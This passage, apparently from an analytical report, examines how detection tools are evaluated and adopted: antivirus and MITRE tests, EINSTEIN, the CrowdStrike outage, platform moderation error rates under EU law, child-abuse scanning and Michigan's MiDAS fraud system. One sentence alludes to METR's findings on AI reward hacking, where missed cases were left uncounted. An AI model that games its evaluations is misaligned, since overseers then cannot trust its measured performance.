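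The Falcon retraction shows that a tester can get a wrong result by setting a product up badly, a mistake the seller might have prevented. But a seller that knows what a test will contain can prepare for the test instead of for real attacks.

In August 2019, in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to revise it. The judge found no facts suggesting that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy, and noted that ESET had voted against the standard. The standard was also voluntary, and NSS Labs had not shown how much power the sellers had in the market. In December, before any court decided which side was right, NSS Labs dropped the case, saying that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced.

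NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) quotes former employees as saying that it had been running out of cash before then, and some thought the antitrust case had been expensive and unwinnable. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs' Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020) adds other possible causes, including trouble at the private equity firm that had bought it in 2019 and an earlier, failed move into selling software. One former employee said that most of the revenue came from sellers, some of whom had lost confidence in the tests. The conflict with sellers may well have contributed to the closure, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

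CrowdStrike told the Delaware court that a wrong ranking among its competitors would reduce its sales, which explains why it fought publication of the test results. The antitrust suit alleged that rivals had cooperated to control the tests, which is close to the opposite of competition. Neither lawsuit shows why customers bought products without reliable results.

### MITRE's tests and the sellers' scores

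After NSS Labs closed, some people in the industry put their hopes in MITRE, a US non-profit. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that real attackers use, and has tested security products against these methods every year since 2019. It chooses one or more known groups of attackers, announces them in advance, and imitates their attacks step by step in a test network. It records which steps each product detected, and how. Sellers take part voluntarily and can adjust their products during the test. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares this to an open-book exam.

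MITRE publishes its test results for free but has traditionally refused to rank the products. MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the tests are not a competitive analysis and only show how each product approaches detection. This makes some sense, because products can succeed in different ways. One may raise an alarm at a suspicious step, which a company without analysts needs, while another logs the step for an analyst to find.

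Sellers produce their own rankings from the results of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting steps that their products had only logged. The next year, Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reported "100% detection accuracy" across 80 simulated attacks. The simulations imitated attackers whose names SentinelOne already knew. Even if the 80 had been independent cases drawn at random, the true miss rate could have been 3.7%.

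To make the test more realistic, the 2024 round included harmless activity and a count of the alerts each product raised. According to Techzine, some sellers responded with settings that raised alerts for all kinds of harmless activity, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said a seller claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a contest.

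The table uses Techzine's figures. MITRE imitates different attackers each year, so the detection rates are not strictly comparable.

| Round | Participants | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50% for about two thirds of participants |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

The 2025 average covers only the participants who stayed, and many of the weaker ones had left, so the jump that year doesn't show that products had improved.

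Strong participants also left MITRE's tests. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the tests took a lot of staff time. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that MITRE may also have made the test too hard, and that it had let an annual planning forum with sellers lapse. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part, called the tests "vendor theater" that sellers entered for publicity.

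A seller that already advertises a perfect score has little to gain from another test and could score lower. Palo Alto Networks announced its withdrawal in a statement that also mentioned its 100% results from the previous two rounds. Competition for publicity probably explains much of how sellers used the tests, and people in the industry say so openly. The idea that it also led companies to withdraw is an inference, because they gave a different reason.

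MITRE promised to revive the forum and changed the format for 2026. MITRE's *RSAC 2026* (2026) advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". Common scoring could stop three sellers from each claiming first place by a different method, but it also brings MITRE closer to the ranking it had avoided. At least one smaller seller, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part.

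### EINSTEIN, a detector with no rivals

The US government's own intrusion detection system, EINSTEIN, did not compete in a market. The Department of Homeland Security runs it to compare internet traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies with signatures of known attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of EINSTEIN in January 2016.

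The auditors selected 489 known vulnerabilities in five widely used programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and checked whether EINSTEIN had signatures for attacks on them. It had some coverage for 29, or about 6%. This figure doesn't measure the share of attacks EINSTEIN caught, because attackers use some vulnerabilities far more than others. Agencies also had other defences. The department couldn't supply a better figure. The GAO found that the department's performance measures did not cover how accurately or effectively EINSTEIN detected attacks, so the department could not describe the system's value.

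A month before the review came out, Congress passed a law requiring civilian agencies to use the system. In December 2018, the GAO found that EINSTEIN had improved but still could not inspect encrypted traffic. Two years later, the security company FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. The attackers had used it to break into at least nine federal agencies. EINSTEIN had not detected the intrusion because it relied on signatures of known attacks, and this one was new.

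Nobody has documented competition as a cause of EINSTEIN's premature acceptance, and it seems unlikely to have been one. The Department of Homeland Security had no rival to beat, and agencies adopted the tool because the law required it. EINSTEIN is therefore good evidence that a tool can be accepted prematurely without competitive pressure to adopt it.

### The update that stopped 8.5 million computers

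A detector can also do harm without missing an attack or raising a false alarm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis that August.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, which it tests extensively and which customers can delay installing. It also sends out small files, called rapid response content, that set what the existing program looks for. These files let CrowdStrike react quickly to new attacks, and at the time they went to all customers at once.

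In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way for its Falcon software to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20. Tests didn't reveal the mismatch because they let the 21st field match anything, so Falcon never had to read it. Several updates of this type then worked. The July update was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and because it runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

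An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't simply download the repair. Releasing the update to a small group of machines first would have exposed the fault while crashing far fewer computers. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, more tests, and more control for customers.

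CrowdStrike had reason to release updates quickly, because customers remain exposed to an attack while the update meant to catch it is being tested. That pressure comes from attackers, so even a monopolist would face it. Competition with other sellers may have added to it, although the root-cause analysis doesn't identify competition as a cause.

Much of the harm fell on people who had never chosen Falcon. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers, ruling that federal airline law overrides their state-law claims, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. In the two-firm game, a ruling like this lowers the share of the harm the firm bears.

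### Whether public tests improved antivirus software

Consumer antivirus software is the best counterexample to this pattern. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives have compared products for many years, using large numbers of recent malware samples and counting both misses and false alarms. Sellers find it harder to prepare for frequent tests with fresh samples than for one announced attack a year, and they have to explain poor results to their customers.

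Microsoft's experience suggests that such tests can matter. In late 2012 its free antivirus program failed to earn AV-TEST's certification. Microsoft objected that 94% of the samples the program missed had not affected any of its customers, which raised a fair question about whether the test set matched real use. By 2018 the program's successor, Windows Defender, was getting full marks for protection from the same laboratory.

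Public embarrassment may have driven that improvement, but Microsoft had other reasons to invest in security, and some of the gain could come from better preparation for the tests. Clancy says sellers also upgrade their products before and after MITRE's evaluations. That is plausible, but Clancy heads the organisation that runs the evaluations. Stronger evidence would come from comparing products that entered the tests with similar ones that didn't, using attacks no laboratory had included in its tests.

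Competition probably helped here, because buyers could compare results that the sellers hadn't produced, which gave sellers a reason to catch more malware. A company still can't learn its own miss rate from a product's good result, especially if its attackers write new malware for each target.

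## Content moderation under legal deadlines and at large scale

An antivirus laboratory can usually find out whether a file is malicious by running it, but a social media platform has no similar test for a joke about a terrorist attack, or for footage of a bombing that one account posts as propaganda and another as evidence of a war crime. Because platforms also receive far more posts than people could review, and governments and the public want harmful ones removed quickly, they rely heavily on automated oversight tools. They published little about the tools' error rates until EU law began to require it.

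### Matching known files and judging new ones

Some tools detect only copies of files already identified as illegal or banned. They convert each image or video into a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and compare it with a list of hashes of those files. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel is altered, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which change little when an image is resized or compressed. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies use to find child abuse images, works this way.

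Hash matching can't catch new material, and people can evade it by editing a file. In the 24 hours after a gunman live-streamed the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. False alarms are rare because unrelated images seldom have similar hashes. But if somebody adds a harmless image to the list by mistake, every platform that shares the list will flag every copy of it.

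A classifier can catch new material. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it scores how likely each post is to break a rule. YouTube wrote in 2019 that such tools work well for content that tends to look alike, such as spam, but that hate speech depends so much on context that people need to review it.

In the same post, YouTube reported that automated systems had been the first to flag over 87% of the 9 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2019. The 9 million excludes harmful videos that neither the software nor a user flagged, so the 87% figure is compatible with almost any miss rate.

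### Who decides what counts as an error

The correct label for a post is decided by people applying a rule, and they can disagree about both the rule and the post. A comment may be lawful in Germany and still break Facebook's rules. If two careful reviewers disagree about 10% of posts, each has a 10% error rate when measured against the other's labels, and a tool with a measured error rate of 8% may be no worse than either of them.

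The labels can also change over time. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, by having reviewers label samples of what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in the prevalence of nudity and violent content largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work, so the figures could have risen even if what users saw had not changed.

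Measurement is still useful, because a tester can publish the reviewers' rate of disagreement next to the tool's error rate. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that experts commissioned by Facebook urged it in 2019 to publish precision and recall, where recall is the share of bad cases a tool catches. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. It already used them internally but kept them from users and regulators.

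### Deadlines and one-sided penalties

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied in full from January 2018. Large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. A company that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million, but the law set no fine for removing lawful posts. Germany repealed most of the law in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced it.

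A simple calculation shows why critics expected platforms to remove too much. Suppose a platform expects to lose *A* if it leaves up an unlawful post and *B* if it removes a lawful one, and the chance that a post is unlawful is *q*. Removing the post is cheaper when *qA* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, which means when

*q* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If removing a lawful post is as bad for the platform as leaving up an unlawful one, the platform removes posts that are more likely unlawful than not. If leaving up an unlawful post is 19 times as bad, it removes any post with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful. A short deadline has a similar effect, because the platform has less time to find out whether a post is unlawful.

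In this calculation, the law raises *A*, while *B* comes mostly from the market, since a platform that deletes lawful posts annoys the users it depends on for revenue. Commercial pressure therefore partly discourages over-removal. *A* is also easy to overestimate, because NetzDG penalised systematic failures rather than single posts. Germany's first fine against Facebook under the law, €2 million in 2019, was for under-reporting complaints.

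The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, gives a platform one hour to remove an item after a national authority orders it to. Persistent failures can bring fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The authority has already found the item, so the platform doesn't need a classifier to comply, and the regulation rules out any obligation to use automated tools. But it encourages automation indirectly, because a platform that catches terrorist content itself will receive fewer overnight orders. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes a combination of machine learning, fixed rules and language models, though X would have reason to keep terrorist propaganda away from users and advertisers even without the regulation.

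The evidence on over-removal is mixed. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under NetzDG, and Twitter about 11%, so neither deleted every reported item. But many of those removals could still have been wrongful if most complaints were baseless. Platforms also checked posts against their own rules, and could remove a lawful post for breaking them without treating it as a NetzDG case.

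The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden. In 2024 it reported that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were lawful, depending on the sample. Many may have broken the platforms' own rules, and page owners may have deleted others. The finding shows that platforms host much less than the law allows, but not that the deadlines are the reason. To show that, researchers would need to compare random samples of posts removed before and after a deadline took effect, and have lawyers judge whether each post was lawful.

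### When YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home

YouTube's classifiers normally send suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. In March 2020, most reviewers had to go home because of the pandemic. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let the software remove more videos without review and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle.

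Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, which YouTube described as more than double the previous quarter's total. The figures for appeals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and those for violent extremism come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

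| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose about as fast as removals, so creators were no more likely than before to contest a removal, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. This is good evidence that the software made more mistakes, but it doesn't show how many. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of removals. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 5.7 million videos were removed by mistake.

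The episode also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because YouTube took away the reviewers and deliberately accepted lower accuracy on extremism and child safety at the same time. Lockdowns may have changed what people uploaded, too.

Facebook removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the same quarter, up from 9.6 million in the previous one. It acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-harm, where it depended more on human reviewers. Facebook also warned that it recorded far fewer appeals because it couldn't always offer them. Anyone who judged its software by appeals would have seen fewer apparent mistakes that quarter because fewer decisions were being checked.

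YouTube brought reviewers back because the software was less precise than people. Neal Mohan, then its product chief, told the Financial Times in September 2020 that the software had removed too many videos that broke no rules. YouTube had also said that reviewers' decisions are used to train the classifiers, so a longer absence would have meant less new training data.

Nobody has shown that a rival or a new legal deadline caused YouTube's switch. The pandemic had removed its reviewers, and YouTube said it was protecting its community, which politicians and advertisers had also been demanding. It also isn't a clear case of accepting a tool too early, because YouTube knew from its reviewers' work that the software raised many false alarms. It said so publicly and added staff for appeals. In most cases it also stopped giving creators strikes, the penalties that can close a channel, for videos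 that nobody had reviewed. However, outsiders couldn't tell how often the software was wrong.

### What platforms disclose under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except small ones, to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report twice a year and give these indicators for each official EU language.

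At first, each company chose its own reporting format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template in which platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. Platforms must explain how they calculated the figures, but the template doesn't prescribe how to choose test cases or establish the right answers. The first reports in this format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025.

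Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures from eight platforms. The table converts recall to a miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. Its last column shows what share of the test cases must have been bad for the other three figures to fit together. A tool's errors consist of missed bad cases and false alarms, so with *m* as the miss rate and *p* as precision,

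share of bad cases = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate | Implied share of bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 48% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 27% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 13% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 7% | roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 5% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 6.2% | about 96% |
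| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | about 75% |
| YouTube (users' videos) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 99.85% | about 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 0.04% | about 59% |

The last column suggests that Facebook and X tested very different collections of posts, which may partly explain why Facebook's tools appear to miss about 35 times as large a share of bad posts as X's. Fewer than one in 100 of Facebook's test posts was bad, as might be expected in a sample of everything on the platform. Three quarters of X's were bad, which would make sense if X tested mainly posts already flagged as suspicious. As with METR's reward hacks, leaving out the cases that nothing had flagged would make the miss rate look too low.

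TikTok's figures support the same conclusion. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These percentages match the recall and precision in TikTok's DSA report. TikTok can count only the violations that people or software find, so its recall seems to be the share of discovered violations that software handled. In August 2025, before the common template, TikTok (2025) had advertised an accuracy of 99.2%. A change of definition probably explains most of the fall in accuracy to 91.8%.

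Snapchat's accuracy, precision and miss rate can't all describe the same set of cases, because that precision and miss rate would put accuracy at about 89% or higher, whatever the share of bad cases. Snapchat and other platforms may have averaged results from several systems, in which case the shares of bad cases implied by their figures are only a rough guide.

YouTube's 99.85% miss rate can be consistent with an accuracy of 98.9% if about 1% of videos break the rules and software almost never removes one by itself. YouTube may have counted a video as a miss even if software flagged it and a reviewer then removed it. Readers can learn very little from such a figure about how often harmful videos stay up.

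The companies also differ on what counts as automated. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with a public EU database in which platforms log individual decisions. X had marked nearly all its decisions there as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Only Facebook and Instagram gave error figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language. A classifier that works well in English may do badly in Maltese with little effect on the overall error rate.

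Outside its DSA reports, Meta also publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of all removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, this was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. These figures are global, so they don't necessarily contradict the 96% and 97% that Meta reports for automated tools in the EU.

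Meta describes its mistakes in 2025 both as about one in ten removals and as less than one in 1,000 posts. These figures are consistent because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all posts. The first is one minus precision, and the second is close to the false alarm rate because nearly all posts are harmless. A user whose post has been removed will care more about the first.

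Meta's prevalence estimates are the most useful part of its reporting for finding harmful posts that moderation missed, since reviewers look at a sample of what users see. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well as to enforce its rules. If similar models do both jobs, a harmful post that both misclassify as harmless won't be counted in the estimate. Meta can guard against this by having people label part of the sample.

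Legal pressure explains much of this disclosure, since Facebook turned down the experts' request in 2019, when publishing was voluntary. The motive for automating is partly commercial. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, notes that TikTok's moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, when automated systems made 94.1% of its removals. Software is cheaper than staff, so TikTok could have made these cuts to save money even without competition. The DSA's reporting duty applies to tools already in use, and a platform that reports a miss rate of 48% can keep the tool running.

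### Why overturned appeals are a poor measure of error

The most widely quoted figures about wrongful removal come from appeals. In its first two years, the DSA led platforms to reverse almost 50 million decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users had appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This percentage covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the platforms' overall false alarm rate.

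An overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. It depends on who appeals, so it can change even when the tool's false alarm rate, the share of harmless posts it removes, stays the same. Suppose a tool checks 1,000,000 harmless posts and wrongly removes 1,000 of them, while correctly removing 9,000 harmful ones. Its false alarm rate is 0.1% and its precision is 90%. If everyone whose post was removed appeals and the appeal reviewers are always right, 10% of appeals succeed. If only 5% of the wronged users appeal, along with 0.5% of the others, 50 of the 95 appeals succeed, or 53%.

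Appeals can also understate a platform's errors. A platform could lower its overturn rate by making appeals hard to find, or by having the classifier that removed a post also decide the appeal. Authors have no reason to appeal when their harmful posts stay up, so their appeals provide no information about the harmful posts a platform misses.

Users can also go to independent bodies that settle disputes outside court. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People who go to this trouble probably have unusually strong cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that this body also hears complaints about posts a platform left up, so an overturned decision can be a failure to remove a post rather than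 a wrongful removal.

Appeals still correct individual mistakes, and a sudden rise in successful appeals is a warning, as it was at YouTube. But to estimate precision, a platform has to recheck a random sample of removals, including those nobody contested.

### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

A false alarm about child abuse can lead to a police investigation, whereas other wrongful removals usually just take down someone's post. In 2022 the New York Times reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor and Google's software had flagged the picture. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. The photograph was new, so matching against known images would not have flagged it.

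EU privacy rules would have prevented messaging companies from scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material. In 2021, Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception that allowed companies to scan voluntarily if their tools were sufficiently reliable. Companies had to report the number and rate of false alarms every year, but not how often their tools missed abuse material.

In its first evaluation, in December 2023, the European Commission found that the companies' reports contained incomplete data in different forms, and that the data did not allow firm conclusions about whether the scanning was proportionate. The Commission adopted a standard form for the reports only in November 2024, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024). By then EU lawmakers had already extended the exception once, to April 2026, without the error figures they needed to judge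 the scanning, even though they had made error reporting a condition of allowing it.

Child-protection groups had a serious reason for wanting the EU's child abuse detection rules renewed. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports to the US centre that collects them, over 2 million of which concerned shared photos or videos of abuse. When the European Parliament voted against another extension in 2026, Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation, called the vote "a devastating failure". Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* quotes Smith warning that every day without detection means more victims. This count doesn't show how many reports were mistaken or how much abuse the tools missed, but it is strong evidence that stopping detection would leave a great deal of material unfound.

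Critics object to searching the messages of people who are not under suspicion, and would do so even if the tools made no mistakes. They also question whether the proposed detection technology is reliable, as more than 800 scientists and researchers did in an open letter described in Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*.

Much of the technical disagreement is about which technology to allow. Suppose people send a billion photos a day through a service, and 1,000 of them show abuse. A tool that looks for matches to known abuse images, and wrongly flags one harmless photo in 100 million, would raise ten false alarms a day. A classifier that looks for new images, and wrongly flags one in 1,000, would raise about a million false alarms, so even if it caught every abusive photo, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The numbers are invented,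 but they illustrate why someone could reasonably support scanning for known images and oppose scanning for new ones.

Parliament took roughly that position in March 2026. It favoured an extension to August 2027, limited to material already identified or reported and to users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected. Talks with the member states failed, and Parliament then rejected the Commission's broader proposal by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The exception lapsed after 3 April.

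CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that since July a new regulation has again allowed companies to look for abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. The regulation runs until 3 April 2028, and negotiators are still working on a permanent law. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, the privacy campaigner Breyer (2026) welcomed the fact that a round of talks in September ended without a deal on what he calls mass scanning.

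Competition played little visible part in this history. The law permitted scanning but did not require it, and the pressure to continue came from child-protection groups, governments and the companies' own wish to keep abuse off their services. A company might fear that stopping alone would make it look worse than its rivals, but it would be protecting its reputation rather than seeking a head start. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from voluntary scanning. They must still decide whether companies may scan for new material and grooming, and whether a judge must approve the targets. Their next meeting is on 8 December 2026.

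## Fraud detection that accused people before its accuracy was checked

A bank that screens card payments learns about most of its software's mistakes within weeks. If the software blocks an honest payment, the customer phones to complain. If it lets a thief's payment through, the cardholder sees it on the next statement and disputes it, and the payment is reversed, which is called a chargeback. Government agencies that look for benefit fraud, and banks that look for money laundering, get far less feedback. People who get away with benefit fraud don't report themselves, and an honest person accused of it may never see the letter.

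### Late, missing and selective labels

Even for card fraud, labels (the ground truth for each case) arrive late. Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 payments in a month and the software blocks 700. A week later, cardholders have reported only 60 of the 300 that went through. The bank then knows of 760 frauds, and its miss rate appears to be 8% when it is really 30%. Most of that gap closes if the bank waits for more reports.

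An agency that investigates only the claims its software flags won't learn how many frauds the software misses, however long it waits. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 1,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. If staff investigate every flagged claim, the agency learns that the software's precision is 20%. It doesn't learn that the software missed 1,800 frauds, 90% of the total, because nobody investigated those claims. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A new tool trained on the 200 known frauds may learn to find only the same kind.

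False alarms can disappear from the records too. Suppose the agency skips the investigation, writes to all 1,000 people and treats anyone who doesn't clear their name as guilty. If 700 of the 800 honest people don't reply and none of the fraudsters clears their name, the agency will record 900 confirmed frauds, and its software will look 90% precise.

Card issuers have good reason to count both missed fraud and false alarms, because they often bear the cost of fraud and can lose an annoyed customer to another bank. Competition helps in this case, but it doesn't help people claiming unemployment benefit, who can't take their claims to a rival agency.

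### MiDAS: the promise and the process

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 recession, and by late 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion (de la Garza, 2020, *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares*). The state's auditor found in 2011 that the agency might have failed to recover hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud penalties. That March, the governor signed a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and funded fraud-detection software. *Unemployment Revisions*, the Michigan Legislature's analysis of the bill, gives a deadline of 1 September 2011 for the first software package. A report on results was due two years after the law took effect.

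The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013, replacing a 30-year-old mainframe at a cost of about $47 million. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) lists its aims as paying only people who were entitled to benefits, handling claims faster, and saving money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) notes that the state also hoped to raise revenue. The agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, and so lost much of its ability to check the software's findings.

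MiDAS used fixed chains of rules. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched up to six years of records for conflicts between what employers and claimants had reported. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which people had little reason to open once their benefits had ended. Claimants had ten days to answer. A letter then gave them 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds. Claimants were found to have committed fraud if they didn't return the questionnaire or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the case summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

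The software's arithmetic created some of the conflicts. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 a week while he was claiming benefits. Lawyers found that when an employer and a worker disagreed, MiDAS treated the employer's account as correct. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, but acknowledged in court years later that it had assumed this from what two other workers had said.

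In other cases the evidence that would have cleared someone never reached the software. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that the agency lost or damaged when it moved data from the old mainframe, and faxed forms that MiDAS couldn't read. One landscaping worker had correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, but it accused him of fraud.

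People found guilty had to repay their benefits plus a penalty of 400%, the highest in the country. Kohl calculates in *Automated Stategraft* that someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 before interest. The agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. By December 2016 it held about $155 million, and the legislature had just taken $10 million of that to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Unlike a firm in the two-firm game, which pays for part of the harm its tool does, Michigan's agency collected money from its false alarms, at least until people contested them.

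### What the reviews of MiDAS found

The agency stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings in August 2015. Under pressure from a member of Congress, it then rechecked about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. People usually quote the 93% figure, and Kohl applies it to all of the more than 60,000 fraud determinations. The full review, reported in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), found lower error rates.

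| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

If the reversals from the first batch stood, about 75% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. The first batch evidently had a higher error rate than the rest, so it overstated the overall rate.

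The computer-only findings therefore had a precision of about 15%. Calculating their false alarm rate would require knowing how many honest claims MiDAS searched. The review also couldn't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because staff rechecked only cases it had flagged.

The lower error rate for cases that reached an investigator suggests that human review helped, though the agency may have referred a different kind of case. Even among these cases, nearly half of the findings were wrong. Charette thinks officials hesitate to question a computer's results, and cites an automated system for rating veterans' disabilities. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings, although the system significantly overestimated the benefits due.

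The agency offered a partial defence, saying that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If so, MiDAS detected overpayments better than fraud, and the mistake was to treat the two as the same. But averaged wages also produced false findings of overpayment. Averaged wages were involved in 72% of the reversals among the first 14,454 investigator cases the agency rechecked (State of Michigan, 2017). A partner at Fast Enterprises, one of the vendors, told de la Garza that the software had worked as the state intended.

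The review covered only cases that the accused person had not appealed. Only 4,955 other cases had been resolved on appeal, so an agency that treated the lack of an appeal as a sign of guilt would have seen little wrong. Many people had moved before the letter arrived. Those who phoned rarely got through, since the agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered in one month of 2014.

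But in April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding on appeal and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Other judges found similar problems that summer, more than a year before the agency stopped. These rulings gave the agency some cases in which the correct outcome was known. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that state officials were still saying in August 2015 that the system saved money and rooted out fraud.

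### Who paid for MiDAS's mistakes

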